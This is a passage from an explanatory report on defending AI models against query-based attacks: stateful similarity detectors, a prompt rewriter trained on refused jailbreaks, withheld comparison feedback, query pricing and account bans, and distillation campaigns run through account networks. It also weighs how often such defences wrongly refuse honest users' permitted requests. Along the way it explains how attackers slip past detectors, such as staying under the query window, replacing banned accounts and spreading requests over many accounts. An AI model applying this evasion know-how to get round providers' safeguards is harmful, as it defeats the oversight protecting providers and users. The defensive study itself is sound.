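If $E(x)$ is the fingerprint of query $x$ and $x_1, \dots, x_{50}$ are its nearest earlier queries, the detector flags $x$ when

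$$\frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50} \lVert E(x) - E(x_i)\rVert < \tau.$$

Chen and colleagues set the threshold $\tau$ so that the detector would flag 0.1% of CIFAR-10's training pictures if they arrived in random order. The delay in step 3 matters because an attacker whose account is closed learns that some recent query was too similar to earlier ones.

In tests, two attacks that see only the classifier's label continued after each detection as if the attacker had opened a new account, and both always succeeded eventually. One triggered 288 detections over an average of 14,720 queries, and the other triggered 6,377 over 325,200. Both were detected once every 51 queries, which is as fast as a detector that needs 50 earlier queries can work.

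An attack that needs 50 queries or fewer therefore escapes it. This hardly mattered for the image attacks in the test, but successful jailbreaks guided by a model's own comparisons averaged fewer than 51 queries on five of the six models that Zhang, Ding and colleagues attacked. A provider could compare each query with fewer neighbours, but to keep false alarms at 0.1% it would have to lower the threshold, and attackers could then avoid detection with smaller differences between queries.

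A false-alarm rate of 0.1% may also be too high if one alarm closes an account. At that rate, a customer who sent 1,000 varied pictures would have about a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. The risk would be lower while the record held few pictures for a new one to resemble. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a real service may need a lower rate.

*Blacklight* (2020) proposed a successor to the first detector, which it said ran only on small image collections and caught a small share of each attack's queries. The first detector caught so few because it cleared its record after every detection, so the next 50 queries passed unnoticed. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), Blacklight cut the success rate of leading attacks to as little as 0%. This isn't directly comparable with the 100% success rate in the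 earlier test, because attackers in that test could replace closed accounts without limit.

*Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) reports that attackers later adapted to these detectors and made them less effective. False alarms also remain a problem, because honest queries can be similar too. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera, which show almost the same scene all day. It also describes a detector that ignores similarity and flags accounts that send many pictures on which the classifier's top two labels are nearly tied. However, an attack is usually close to success by the time the attacker can produce such pictures.

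### Learning from refused prompts

Similarity is harder to interpret in text. A teacher who grades 300 essays with the same instructions sends 300 mostly identical prompts, and a copywriter revising a product description sends the same kind of near-identical prompts as the kettle seller. A detector could avoid flagging the teacher by comparing only the essays, but no measure of similarity can distinguish the copywriter's honest revisions from manipulative ones.

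Some defences for language models use the model's refusals as evidence of an attack. In *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization*, Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin (2025) placed a small language model in front of the target to rewrite every prompt. They first trained this rewriter to recover the plain harmful request from a disguised one, then rewarded it when the target refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones well. In use, the system treats any prompt the target refuses as an attack and keeps training the rewriter so that the target is more likely to refuse similar prompts.

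A run of near-identical attacks could push all these updates in the same direction and distort the rewriter. Kaneko and colleagues therefore split each update into a part that repeats earlier updates and a part that is new:

$$g' = \lambda g_{\parallel} + g_{\perp}.$$

The defense sets $\lambda$ to 0.01, which keeps only a hundredth of the repeated part $g_{\parallel}$ and leaves the new part $g_{\perp}$ unchanged. Without this step, the attack success rate on Llama 3 was about 11 percentage points higher.

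The table shows average success rates for jailbreak methods that repeatedly revise a prompt, with four methods for GPT-4o mini and five for the other models. Another model, Llama Guard, judged whether the replies were harmful. The competing defence that was strongest on average uses the model's reply to reconstruct what the user probably asked.

| Target | No defence | Strongest competing defence | Rewriter without updates | Rewriter with updates |
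|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 53% | 43% | 28% |
| OLMo 2, 13 billion parameters | 84% | 61% | 54% | 35% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 94% | 63% | 55% | 32% |

The last two columns isolate the benefit of learning during the attack, which was 15 to 23 percentage points. New accounts wouldn't help the attacker here, because the rewriter learns from every refused prompt, whoever sent it. But about three in ten attacks still succeeded, and none of the attack methods was designed to exploit the updates.

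It is less clear how much the defense harms honest users. On harmless prompts, the defended models had slightly better perplexity than undefended ones, meaning their output fit a reference answer slightly better, but this doesn't show how many harmless prompts the system refused. The system also treats a mistaken refusal as an attack, which trains the rewriter to cause more refusals like it. Kaneko and colleagues counteract this by mixing in earlier examples of harmless prompts.

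Mistaken refusals would also make up more of the training examples in a real service. In the experiment, about a third of the prompts were harmful. Suppose instead that one prompt in 1,000 is harmful and the model wrongly refuses 1% of the rest. About ten of every eleven refusals would then be mistakes, and the rewriter would learn mostly from them.

*From static to adaptive* (2025) proposes another defence that keeps a memory of attacks. It notes that iterative jailbreaks generally succeed more often than simple disguises, which is a reason to focus on the sequence of attempts.

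### Refusing to compare

A model can also refuse to give the feedback, as GPT-4o mini did in Zhang and colleagues' jailbreak trials, which left the search with no usable signal. Refusing removes all the leakage only if the model always gives the same refusal, so that its answer has zero entropy. If it refuses only some comparisons, its refusals can show the attacker which prompts look more dangerous.

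Nobody has measured how much protection this gives. Zhang and colleagues published no jailbreak success rate for GPT-4o mini. An attacker without comparisons can still try random strings until one works, or have a model that is less likely to refuse compare the strings, as AutoInject did for prompt injection.

Zhang and colleagues suggest training models to withhold feedback that could guide an attack, and restricting statements of confidence on security-sensitive queries. They warn that this could damage legitimate uses. The damage depends on which comparisons the model refuses.

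Graders and LLM judges can't refuse all comparisons, because comparing is their job. An editor who asks which of two product descriptions is more persuasive is asking the same question as the kettle seller. Refusing it would inconvenience many writers to stop a few manipulators, who could get the answer from another model anyway.

Refusing to compare two attempts to obtain a forbidden reply turns away far fewer legitimate users, since few people outside safety testing need that comparison. The refusal can also be narrow enough to allow other safety work. In the same jailbreak experiments, GPT-4o mini still served as one of the two models that judged whether replies were harmful. But a refusal this narrow doesn't protect against prompt injection.

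Safety testers also need to compare attacks, and their queries look just like an attacker's. A provider could exempt verified testers, but that would give criminals a reason to pose as testers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) lists security research programmes among the routes that people most often exploit to set up fraudulent accounts.

### What limits and prices buy

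Providers can charge for queries or cap them, which limits a search even if they haven't detected it. Chen and colleagues cite a price of $1.50 per 1,000 queries for Google's image-recognition service. The table combines that price with the 500 free queries a day that the retailer JD allowed on its image search. It also assumes that a new account costs the attacker $1 and that a detector closes each account at its 51st query.

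| Queries | Query fees | Time with one account, no detector | Accounts needed with the detector | Total cost with the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.02 | less than a day | 1 | $1.02 |
| 100 | $0.15 | less than a day | 2 | $2.15 |
| 10,000 | $15 | 20 days | 197 | $212 |

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, successful jailbreaks took fewer than ten queries on average on GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4.1 mini, and fewer than 100 on each of the six models. Both image attacks that Chen and colleagues tested needed more than 10,000 queries on average. Query limits and prices can therefore stop attacks that need many thousands of queries, but they barely hinder an attacker who needs only a few dozen.

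The average number of queries per successful attack understates how many an attacker needs against a resistant model, because it leaves out the queries used in failed attempts. On Claude Sonnet 4, 20 of 50 jailbreak attempts succeeded, after an average of 79.3 queries. If every failed attempt used the full allowance of 200 queries, the attacker made about 379 queries per success. At one cent per query, each success would still cost less than $4.

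Raising prices would hurt honest users more than attackers. At $1 per query, a jailbreak that takes 12.5 queries would cost $12.50, while a university grading 10,000 essays would pay $10,000.

Charging for queries works better when the detector also stores past queries. Suppose an attacker wants to keep one account and the detector stores its last 10,000 queries. To avoid each detection, the attacker would have to send 10,000 unrelated pictures to push the earlier ones out of the record. Chen and colleagues calculated that this would raise the cost of one altered image from about $20 to about $1,500. If the detector instead stored every query for 100 hours, waiting for the record to expire would take more than a year in total.

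Those figures assume that the attacker can't cheaply replace a banned account. The attack in the calculation triggered 97 detections, so if new accounts cost $1 each, the attacker could accept every ban and finish for about $120. The price of a new account limits how much detection can cost an attacker, which is why providers ask for phone numbers and payment cards.

### Networks of accounts

Attackers can get a very large number of accounts. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The alleged purpose was distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. By those figures, the accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, so many could have passed for ordinary customers if Anthropic had looked only at volume.

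One of the companies, DeepSeek, had Claude grade responses against written criteria, which Anthropic says "made Claude function as a reward model". This is the clearest public account by a provider of outsiders using its model as a grader on a large scale. Anthropic attributes more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek but doesn't say how many involved grading. It noticed synchronised traffic, identical usage patterns and shared payment methods across accounts, and says it traced the accounts to particular researchers through request metadata.

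A single grading request would have looked harmless. The evidence came from links between accounts, which a detector that keeps a separate record for each account would miss. Anthropic also found one reseller managing more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts, mixing distillation with unrelated customers' requests and replacing banned accounts. If a network of that size sent 50 queries from each account, it could make a million queries without triggering Chen and colleagues' detector.

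Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a closer example of an attack search than DeepSeek's grading, which isn't evidence that anyone searched for text that fools Claude. An unnamed lab sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract the model's hidden reasoning. Most failed, and the lab used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. The lab needed only to see which requests succeeded, so this was a search with a success-or-failure oracle. A detector looking for near-identical queries might have missed it because the techniques differed.

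OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes another attempt, begun in early July 2026, to extract protected reasoning. Its operators manipulated interactions with the model without breaking into any database. A Chinese news article, 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), reports that OpenAI now closes whole networks of accounts at a time, and has banned thousands or even tens of thousands in a week. Replacing a network costs more than replacing one account, but closing a network can also cut off customers whose only link to the distillers is a shared reseller.

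US agencies recommend looking for such links across companies as well. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) say that the campaigns spread their requests over several providers so that none sees the whole pattern. They advise providers to share data, watch for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Altering answers confines the harm to flagged accounts, but the agencies say that the companies behind the campaigns already check answer quality to detect such countermeasures.

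Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports that new methods cut the data distillers collected by 90% to 99%. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) adds that the classifiers raise false alarms less than 0.1% of the time, and that customers may have to pay for legitimate requests that the system blocks. At 0.1%, a business making 10,000 honest requests would have about ten blocked. These methods protect Claude's reasoning, so the figures don't show how well Anthropic can detect someone who asks only for grades or comparisons. The companies reporting distillation attacks also compete with the labs they accuse, and none gives the share of abusive accounts that escaped detection.

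### Searching on a copy

An attacker who has a copy of the model or judge can run the search on it without sending the provider anything. Chen and colleagues say that their defence doesn't work if the attacker obtains the model, and that it can't detect attacks prepared entirely on a substitute. An attacker could train a substitute for a judge on a large number of its grades. The provider might detect the attacker collecting those grades, but it would have no record of the search that followed.

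The transferred images and fake tool descriptions that fooled GPT models showed that a rough substitute can be enough. Against attacks like these, a provider has to make the model's verdict harder to change. Chen and colleagues therefore combined their detector with a classifier trained on attacks against other models. This cut one transferred attack's success rate from 73.8% to 14.4%, but raised the classifier's error rate on ordinary pictures from 7.8% to 14.6%.
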